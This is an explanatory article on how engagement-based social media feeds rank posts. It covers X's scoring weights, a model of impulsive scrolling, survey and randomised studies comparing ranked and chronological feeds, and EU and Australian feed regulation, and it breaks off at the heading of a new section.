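# Alternatives to engagement-based recommendation: ranking for stated goals, low toxicity and novelty

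## How does an engagement-ranked feed decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a particular person from a stock too large to look through. Social media feeds use one, as do the suggestions on YouTube and Netflix. Most large systems order items mainly by the predicted probability that the person will click on, like, reply to, share or keep watching them. Recorded actions like these are called engagement signals, and this way of ordering items is called engagement-based ranking. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to it in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that came out of a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

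The alternatives include showing the newest posts first, ranking by what people say they want, demoting insulting posts, and favouring posts that political opponents both approve of. Nearly all of them keep most of the engagement-ranking system and change one part of it, so they are hard to understand without knowing the parts.

### From 1,700 candidates to one list

Among engagement-ranked feeds, outsiders know X's best, because the company published large portions of its code in 2023, 2025 and 2026. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how the 2025 version works. When a user opens the For You feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and about 35 other sources supply posts from accounts the user doesn't follow that seem close to the user's interests. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already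 seen and anything older than 48 hours.

Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it or reposting it. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the most important predictors in many cases are how often this user has engaged with similar posts and how often other people have engaged with this one. Neural networks help most when there is little of this history.

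The system then has to turn 15 numbers into one. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which stands for how much the platform values that action, and adds up the results. The sum is the ranking score:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

X's code then applies more multipliers to the scores. By default, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 0.75 of its score, and a reply from such an account keeps 0.5625 (0.75 applied twice), though X can override these defaults. After the posts are ranked, more filters can remove those that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. Finally, the system adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

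X has since replaced the model that makes the predictions. X describes the 2026 model as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and says it scores posts from accounts the user follows together with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The final score is still a weighted combination of predicted actions.

The system uses what the user does with the list as training data for its next round of predictions. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom work at Instagram, acknowledge a side effect in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. Popular creators get more exposure, which brings them more engagement and then still more exposure. They also note that people who understand this process will click on things deliberately to teach the system what they want. If the system never shows someone a post, it gets no evidence about whether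 that person would have liked it.

### Three posts and a weight

Suppose a much simpler feed, an invented one, that predicts only likes and replies and counts a reply as worth five likes:

score = p(like) + 5 × p(reply)

Three posts are competing for the top of one user's screen.

| Post | p(like) | p(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an insulting political post | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| B: a friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
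| C: a woodworking video, on a topic the user has never opened | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo as the insult, but the insult ranks first because it is more likely to draw a reply and the formula weights replies heavily. With a reply weight of 3 the two posts would tie, and with any lower weight the photo would rank above the insult. No choice of positive weights would put the woodworking video first, because the user is more likely both to like the photo and to reply to it. The user's enjoyment of the video affects its rank only so far as it shows up as a like or a reply.

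Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe predicting reactions as a forecasting task and weighting them as a judgment that the platform makes about what each reaction is worth. In the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The 2025 code had zeros in place of the weights, so outsiders couldn't tell from it which actions X was rewarding. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported for the Russian site SecurityLab that the working values came out on 13 August 2026 and gave copying a post's link 40 times the weight of a like. The reply weight had by then dropped to 5.0, according to Li and Gao.

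Weights can also be negative. Predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", already counted heavily against a post in Twitter's 2023 formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which adds that platforms adjust their weights often. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each code release with an AI model's help, reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with a like at 0.708. If this one person's reading of the code is right, a 1% chance of a "not interested" tap cancels out a 79% chance of a like.

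Platforms set the weights partly from experience. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had found that actions requiring more effort tend to matter more for whether people keep using a platform. For example, a long comment matters more than a short one, and a bookmark or a new follow matters more than a glance. That would explain why replies are weighted so heavily. But the platforms had no agreed method for finding the best weights. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a platform can only try a few combinations. Records of past behaviour are plentiful, but people who reply a lot differ in many ways from people who don't, so it is hard to isolate the effect of replying.

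Whatever the weights, adding up reactions also lets a surplus of one make up for a shortage of another at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation, using tweets about the 2024 US election, and tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three quarters of these gave posts linking to unreliable sites more exposure, relative to posts linking to reliable ones, than the published weights did. Adding a gate that shrinks the whole score of any post with too few predicted replies and quotes helped more than changing the weights. This is only a simulation, however, and the gate treats replies as a sign of thought, so it would do little to lower the score of Post A, which people answer because it insults them.

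### Why platforms settled on engagement

Every session produces engagement data as a by-product, whereas item-level surveys, which ask about one post, take work to design and reach only a small fraction of users. Predicting clicks is also a well-defined technical problem with a record of success. Cunningham contrasts it with judging the quality of content, which is open-ended and hard to validate. He adds that "hard-headed engineers" often regard engagement as the user's real preference and anything else as paternalism.

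The larger reason is retention, meaning whether and how often people come back. For years, several platforms have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed, and those users spend less time on the platform and return less often. Cunningham argues that retention is what executives care about, and that they would give up a good deal of engagement to increase daily active users, the usual measure of retention.

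In 2012, for example, YouTube moved from ranking videos by expected clicks to ranking them by a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Watch time is also an engagement signal, so YouTube was still ranking by engagement, although the move is sometimes described as a break with it.

Findings about retention come mostly from randomised experiments, which the industry calls A/B tests. A platform randomly assigns users to different versions of a feed, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the feed. To compare effects on measures as different as minutes of use and political feelings, researchers express them in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of a measure across people. An effect of 0.1 SD is small. On a bell-shaped measure, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the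 54th.

### Four things called "maximising"

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things that "maximising engagement" can mean for a platform. The first is company goals, such as daily active users or revenue. The second is long-run team goals, typically set over six to twelve months. A team measures its progress on these against a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who receive none of the team's changes during that period. The third is launch criteria, the metrics used to decide whether a change goes live after a week or two of testing. The fourth is the weights in the ranking score, the only one of the four included in the three-post example.

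A ranking change can reduce watch time at first and increase it later. In a case that Cunningham and colleagues cite, YouTube lowered the scores of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less. By three months, they were watching more than a holdout group that had kept the old ranking. A team that judged launches on two weeks of watch time would have rejected the change, while a team with a longer-term goal would have kept it, even though the company's overall goal was the same for both.

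A company may want loyal users and still run a feed tuned to quick reactions. Cunningham thinks teams get short-term engagement targets mainly because those are easier to measure. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter. According to the same commentary, staff will build for engagement if their promotions and bonuses depend on engagement figures, whatever the company's stated goal.

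People inside the platforms find this account too simple. Arcamona and colleagues write that Instagram aims for "user value" and doesn't try to keep people in the app for as long as possible. They point out that surveys feed into the ranking of its short videos, and that some sensationalist or misleading posts are ineligible for recommendation however much engagement they attract. They have an obvious interest in the matter, but they agree with the critics about the mechanics more than one might expect. Cunningham also counts hundreds of adjustments to the core score, including for spam, media type and whether the user follows the author. The disagreement is mostly about how much these adjustments change the ranking, which can't be determined without knowing their weights.

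### What an alternative can change

A chronological feed drops all engagement signals and shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, so A, B and C would be ordered only by when they were posted. A feed can also drop engagement signals for only some posts. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. If the invented feed did the same with replies, post A's score would be only the 0.05 from likes, and it would fall from first place to last, below the woodworking video.

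More often a platform keeps the engagement predictions and adds other terms to the score. These might be a prediction of how the user would answer a survey question, or a quality signal, which is a score that is the same for every user, such as an estimate of how likely the post is to be spam. Post A leads post B, the friend's photo, by 0.10, so a penalty for insults of more than 0.10 would put the photo on top. The woodworking video would need a bonus of more than 0.34 to reach the top, about three times its present score. Small additions can change the order of high-scoring posts whose scores are close, but they do little for a post with low predicted engagement.

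To show a post that the user is unlikely to reply to, it may be easier to constrain the list than to change the scores. A platform can require that no author gets two posts in a row, or that one place in ten goes to a topic the user has never opened. Such a rule can give the post a place without inflating its predicted chance of a reply. Researchers who can't change a platform's scores can also apply these rules by reordering the finished list, which is known as reranking.

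Feeds in use already combine these methods. In the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the engagement-ranked feeds were full production systems whose scores included quality terms and much else, and the chronological feeds usually kept some quality filters and rules for variety. These experiments therefore compare two mixtures, and interpreting their results depends a good deal on what was in each.

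## Do people want what they engage with?

Engagement-based ranking depends on the assumption that someone who replies to a post or watches a video to the end probably wants more of the same. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Platforms would have little reason to ask users what they want if the two nearly always agreed.

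In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a bowl of potato chips to explain why people might not want what they engage with. A guest at a party eats nearly all the chips almost without noticing. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine. A platform is in the host's position because it sees how much people consume but has little data on whether they are glad they did. It can therefore make things worse for its users even if it wants only to please them and doesn't care about advertising revenue.

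### How a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg and colleagues model this by splitting the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at one post after another. If a post hooks the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open the app, and it can estimate how a session will go, including the part it won't control.

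The average post is worth *v* to the reflective self, and spending the same time on something else would be worth *W*. After each post, the reflective self is still interested with probability *q*. Each post hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, a probability that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per post, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. After that the posts are worth nothing to the user, who nevertheless keeps scrolling until one of them fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each costs the user *W*. So:

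posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The user stays interested for ten posts on average and gains 1 from each. If the platform increases only the moreishness of its posts, the averages per session are as follows.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
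| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement nearly doubles between the first row and the fourth, while the user loses nine tenths of the benefit. At 0.95, a session would last 29 posts and leave the user worse off by 9, so the user stops opening the app and engagement, after climbing steadily, falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people, often among the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

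The platform could also have raised the average session from 10 posts to 14 by finding posts that held the reflective self's interest for longer, with no moreishness. The net value would then have been 14 instead of 6. Sessions average 14 posts either way, so the two changes would look the same in an A/B test that measured only session length.

Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. If *v* rose from 2 to 3 as *p* went from 0 to 1, the user's net value would increase until *p* was about 0.68 and then fall. Engagement would keep growing until *p* reached about 0.95, where the net value would be zero. A platform that increased engagement would therefore help its users over most of that range before it started to harm them.

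The model describes what could happen, but it doesn't measure how moreish real feeds are. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. To find out whether a real feed shows people things they would rather not see, someone has to ask them.

### What 806 Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025, but the data come from two weeks in February 2023, when 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the engagement-based feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated the posts from both feeds in random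 order, and many repeated the survey with new posts, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

For every post, participants judged how the author felt, reported how the post made them feel, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it (yes, indifferent or no). If they considered the post political, they also said how far left or right it leaned, how it made them feel about each side, and whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, which the researchers call out-group animosity.

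The table gives the average difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one. A positive number means that the engagement-based feed scored higher.

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the posts | +0.24 |
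| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see posts like these | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see posts like these, political posts only | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the engagement-based selection 0.06 SD more than posts sorted by time, a small gain for a system that predicts each user's reactions to each post. For political posts, the engagement-based selection did worse than sorting by time. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform.

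The engagement-based feed seems more intense rather than simply more unpleasant. The largest effect was on anger, but readers also reported more happiness, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would report less anger.

Participants might have misjudged posts by people they disagree with, so the researchers also asked GPT-4 the questions about content and found the same pattern. They compared each person's engagement-based feed with the newest posts from accounts that person follows, so the differences can't be explained only by people choosing to follow angry accounts. This comparison doesn't fully separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices, because people tend to follow accounts that the feed has already shown them. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and answering questions about each post is quite different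 from scrolling past it.

### A feed rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They gave a post 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no, and kept the ten posts with the most points, breaking ties at random. The engagement predictions no longer directly affected the order, although they had helped determine which posts were available.

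Compared with the engagement-based feed, this one was happier and less angry, sad and anxious. It was also less partisan and had less out-group animosity. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Animosity fell because the feed had less hostility towards the reader's own side, while the share of political posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how they made readers feel about either side.

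So people's considered answers were not especially tolerant. Earlier work by Agan and colleagues had suggested that they might be, because ranking Facebook posts by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose, and so may still do it after reflection.

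With only three possible answers, ties were very common. If someone said yes to fourteen posts, four had to be left out, and the original method picked those at random. In a variant, the researchers broke ties according to whether a post expressed out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile posts compared with both of Twitter's feeds, without showing people more posts from their own side. Participants still got the posts they most wanted, so many of them must have had enough acceptable posts that dropping the hostile ones made little difference by their own account.

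It is hard to say how far this would carry over to a real platform, because the pool of posts was tiny. The two original feeds shared 2.35 posts on average, which left about 18 different posts, so the rebuilt feed had to keep more than half of them. Twitter had also picked about half the pool for its predicted engagement. People might welcome civil posts from their opponents, but the pool may have contained hardly any, while a platform choosing from 1,700 candidates could look for them.

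### Values on X, and the trouble with replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that compares the feed with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. It recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts in their feeds.

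For posts from accounts each participant followed, the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed. They correlated the result with the participant's own ranking of the values, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (the same order). Posts from followed accounts matched participants' values moderately well, at 0.30, but the values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated negatively with participants' own, at −0.15. For example, the algorithm made posts about security, tradition and following rules more likely to appear, and posts about caring for others less likely.

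Epstein and colleagues also recorded what people did during the next 24 hours.

| Compared with participants' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but their replies show almost no such pattern. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded actions, but Twitter's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats on X argue with posts they object to, and the system then learns to predict more replies from them and shows them more similar posts.

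This explanation fits the numbers, but the evidence for it is thin. The behavioural data cover 961 actions by 149 people, of which only about 65 can have been replies. The study is also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the feedback loop still needs a causal test. When they repeated the study, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The mismatch therefore looks fairly solid for Democrats but is roughly zero for Republicans.

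Press coverage went beyond the paper's findings. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university's AI institute, people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That contradicts the figures for likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies. 404 Media's headline, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), refers to ragebait (posts designed to make people angry), but the study measured values, not provocation.

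X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, nevertheless supported part of the ragebait story in a post quoted by 404 Media. Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, and that the company knew users were shown more of it when they replied angrily. X had since multiplied that prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The article gives no data to check this. If Bier is right, X fixed much of the problem without asking users anything, by giving predicted replies more weight on friends' posts.

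Ranking directly by values would change a feed much more. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-sorted people's feeds by the weights they gave to different values, and the new order differed substantially from the engagement-based one. Epstein told 404 Media that this approach could create "value echo chambers", and the rebuilt Twitter feeds give some support to that worry.

### Is behaviour the better guide?

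Cunningham describes engineers who regard engagement as the user's real preference, and their case is reasonable. People can say in a survey that they want calm and informative posts without having to read any. Their time is limited, so how they spend it is some evidence of what they want. Someone who tells researchers that they dislike political arguments but keeps joining them may just be giving the respectable answer.

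This objection works better against the X study than against the Twitter one. Participants on X rated abstract values, and a person can care about kindness and still want to read about crime. They may also reply to an opponent because they think a bad argument deserves an answer, and be glad they did. The Twitter participants rated particular posts by saying whether they wanted more like them. They probably weren't trying to impress the researchers, since they rejected their opponents' posts but kept posts attacking those opponents.

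The advice to "trust behaviour" also leaves open which behaviour to trust, because following, liking, reposting and replying are all behaviour. On X, follows, likes and reposts fit people's stated values, but replies mostly didn't. Somebody has to decide how much each action counts, and they can't do that from the actions alone.

A platform could measure whether people come back instead of what they do once they are there. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits should be better evidence of what users want than long sessions. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that learns from when users return, for roughly this reason. But in the worked example the user opens the app whether a session is worth 10 or 1, so retention would show only that the value was above zero. To tell 10 from 1, a platform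 needs other evidence, such as survey answers, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount could help if the platform combined it with a model of impulsive behaviour.

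## Is a chronological feed a good substitute?

A chronological feed is the only common alternative that doesn't use engagement predictions. In the three-post example, the friend's photo would rank above the insult if the friend had posted later, and the woodworking video would appear only if the user followed its creator. A chronological feed therefore changes both the order of the posts and the pool they come from.

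### What Meta and Twitter measured

In an early Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent had dropped by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Cunningham and colleagues list this test with two experiments that ran for months or years.

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, academics working with Meta, moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a mostly chronological feed for three months. They published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Twitter ran its own experiment, keeping a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016.

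| Chronological feed on | Change in use | Change in the share of low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent: −20% | Posts from untrustworthy sources: +70% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent: −10% | Posts from untrustworthy sources: +20% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Posts seen per day: −38% | "Marginally abusive" posts: +8% |

The last column gives shares of the feed, but people on a chronological feed also see fewer posts. On Twitter, the share of abusive posts was 8% higher but the feed was 38% smaller, which works out to about a third fewer abusive posts a day. On Facebook, if the number of posts fell in proportion to time spent, people still saw about 36% more posts from untrustworthy sources than before.

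Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes, even though the political content of people's feeds had changed substantially. For a few years this was the best evidence available, and it suggested that ranking had little influence on people's political views.

The drop in use is bad for a company that sells advertising, but it doesn't show that users were worse off. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Meta and other platforms have said for years that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm, but that engagement always declines when they get one. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, sessions could get shorter because the posts are less interesting or because fewer of them keep people scrolling against their better judgment. Users' own ratings don't suggest a great loss, since the Twitter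 users Milli and colleagues surveyed liked the engagement-based selection only slightly more than the chronological one.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Both of those long experiments compared people on a chronological feed with people on the usual ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the opposite switch, from chronological to engagement-based. They recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. At the start, 76% of participants were using the engagement-based For You feed, the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological Following feed.

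The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished the study. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

This gave the researchers two experiments. They could compare people who switched feeds with those who didn't, both among the 1,206 who began on the chronological feed and among the 3,759 who began on the engagement-based feed.

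| Measure | Effect of switching on (SD) | Effect of switching off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. People who switched it on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other, didn't change in either experiment, and neither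 did life satisfaction.

The group that could switch the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on, so a shortage of participants can't explain why switching it off had no effect. Gauthier and colleagues think the reason is whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the engagement-based feed, compared with 22% in the chronological one, and conservative posts were also somewhat more common in the former. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. After seven weeks, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

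People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in whom they followed. Their chronological feed showed posts from accounts they had followed while using the algorithmic one. Although a chronological feed doesn't use engagement predictions, earlier predictions helped determine whose posts a long-standing user sees in it.

If this is right, it would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect, since their participants kept following the same accounts. It fits an earlier experiment in which people stopped using Facebook entirely, so they no longer saw posts from the accounts they followed there, and became less polarized.

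Another possible explanation is that the 24% who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users. They were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results, but these people may also have had a stronger wish for control, for example, and reacted differently for that reason. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign new users to a feed before they followed anyone. The results also describe X in 2023, and they seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

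### Moving everyone at once

Experiments like these change the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they can't show how public debate would change if a whole country switched. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate this with a simulation of Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022.

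Their model first estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, based on what similar users retweeted and how much each account posts. It then estimates which of these posts the user retweets. When the researchers gave every simulated user a chronological feed, users retweeted a little less and spread their retweets more evenly across accounts. The audiences of different accounts also overlapped more. These changes occurred in every month they simulated.

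So a chronological feed might loosen up a debate even if no individual's opinions change. But in this model, users only retweet accounts they retweeted the month before, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which is how Gauthier and colleagues think X's algorithm influenced people.

### Why a calmer feed can contain more junk

The evidence so far seems to conflict. Milli and colleagues found much less anger in Twitter's chronological feed than in its engagement-based one, yet the platforms' experiments found more untrustworthy and abusive posts in chronological feeds. This is partly because anger and untrustworthiness are different properties. Cheerful but false health tips, for example, are untrustworthy without being angry.

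Facebook's normal ranking uses engagement predictions, but it also uses quality signals, such as fact-checkers' labels and estimates of whether a website gets much traffic from outside Facebook. Moving someone to a mostly chronological feed removes many of these signals along with the engagement predictions, so the 70% increase on Facebook is the effect of removing both.

Cunningham and colleagues report that many platform staff at a workshop had found that low-quality posts tend to have higher predicted engagement. If so, ranking by predicted engagement alone would make a feed worse, and Facebook's quality signals more than made up for this. But comparing a normal ranked feed with a chronological one can't confirm this, because both feeds would need to have the same quality signals.

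Chronological order also rewards frequent posting. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, write that chronological feeds "naturally reward spam-like behavior". Suppose a user follows 40 friends who each post once a day and two pages that each post 30 times a day. The two pages supply 60 of the 100 daily posts, and either could take up more of the feed by posting more.

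Ranking by engagement probably reduces the advantage of posting often. In the model that Pisani and colleagues fitted to Italian Twitter, an account that posted twice as much got less than twice the views.

Not all frequent posters are spammers. Newspapers post all day, which may partly explain why news organisations supplied 27% of the posts in X's chronological feed but only 11% in the engagement-based one. A platform could limit how many posts one account gets in a row and keep its spam filters without predicting engagement. The chronological feeds in the experiments usually had some rules of this kind, and stricter ones might improve the results.

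### What the EU requires

Lawmakers have supported switching off algorithms more strongly than the evidence may justify. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling (roughly, using personal data to predict someone's interests).

That version doesn't have to be chronological. According to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*, TikTok announced in 2023 that its European feeds without personalisation would show popular local and global videos, with separate chronological feeds for followed accounts and friends. Ranking videos by popularity doesn't require predicting what a particular user will do, but it still relies on engagement. If the invented feed ranked posts by everyone's likes and replies, an insult that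 started a big argument could still come first for every user.

Users also have to know that the option exists. Europe grants the right to a feed without profiling, but platforms don't have to tell users about it, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*. This matters because few people change optional settings.

### What Australia has passed so far

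Under the policy announced in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* in September 2026, platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. Choosing a default does more than having a Following tab, because even an app with a good Following tab can return people to recommendations each time they open it.

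The choice offered under the plan determines which accounts the posts come from but not their order, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Hutchinson's article therefore goes too far in describing the plan as a move to "chronological defaults". A platform could presumably rank the posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. A user who follows both the friend and the person who posted the insult would then still see the insult at the top.

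Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reports that platforms must offer an easily found switch to turn off algorithmic feeds. But the September draft didn't directly address the choice of feed, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, a law firm's commentary. That draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) instead let the communications minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", and gave control over the kind of content a service recommends as an example.

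The House of Representatives amended the bill before it passed, but the minister still has to make the rules. When Parliament voted, the government was consulting on which services the rules should cover and how the controls should work. For now, the law allows the choice to be made compulsory, but Australians have no new control in their apps. The wider duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition. A company that breaches the duty could face a penalty of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

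The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate. According to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, the Greens had called for a stronger rule requiring platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone algorithmic content. The opposition objected to the bill as censorship.

"The algorithm" is hard to define precisely. The September draft would stop social media services from running recommender features for children under 16. It defines a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information associated with the user's account and displays it to them. Read literally, this seems to include a chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account, so the ban could cover chronological feeds too.

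The experiment on X suggests that if the Australian plan goes ahead, existing users who choose a feed of followed accounts won't change their political views within a few weeks. They will start with the accounts they already follow. New users who choose this feed from the first day might end up following quite different accounts, but no experiment described here included such people.

### What the Knight-Georgetown group wants instead

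In 2023 and 2024, lawmakers in 35 US states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms, some of which treat chronological order as the better alternative. Moehring and colleagues think such laws are misdirected. They call the choice between today's default feeds and chronological or non-personalised ones a false choice, because a platform could design many other feeds. Some of those would still be personalised and use engagement signals, but they would give more weight to signals that indicate what a person values, such as a long comment, than to passive scrolling.

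They also have practical objections. Some platforms have no follow button, so a rule about followed accounts can't work there. Banning one kind of ranking also leaves in place staff rewards for short-term growth, which their own proposals address.

| Area | What platforms would have to do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish the input data and weights in their ranking, the metrics they use for long-term user value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design it |
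| Choice | Offer an easily accessible choice of recommender systems, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and respect what users ask to see or block |
| Minors | Use a system designed for long-term value by default, or a non-personalised one if they know too little about what that value is |
| Experiments | Run holdouts of 12 months or longer at all times, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them |
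| Outside the US: defaults | Design every user's default feed for long-term value |
| Outside the US: public content | Keep publishing samples of the most widely spread posts, the most engaged-with posts and what a typical user sees |
| Outside the US: harm | Measure the harm that recommendations do to at-risk groups and publish the results |

Several members of the group also helped write up the workshop, so the two documents aren't independent. The argument is still good within the limits of the experiments, which compared engagement-based ranking with chronological order and found that neither did well on every measure.

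Chronological order is easier for a regulator to check than "long-term value", because anyone can verify it by looking at the times on the posts. The meaning of "long-term value" depends on how it is measured, and under these proposals the platform would choose the measure. The published metrics and audited holdouts would make a bad choice easier to spot. Even so, for minors the group prefers a non-personalised feed to one based on a guess about long-term value.

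Pisani and colleagues found some support for a compromise in their simulation. Another change they designed to the recommendations increased retweets, spread attention across more accounts and made audiences overlap more. Its gains in attention spread and audience overlap were only about a tenth of the chronological feed's.

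## Can a feed be ranked by what people say in surveys?

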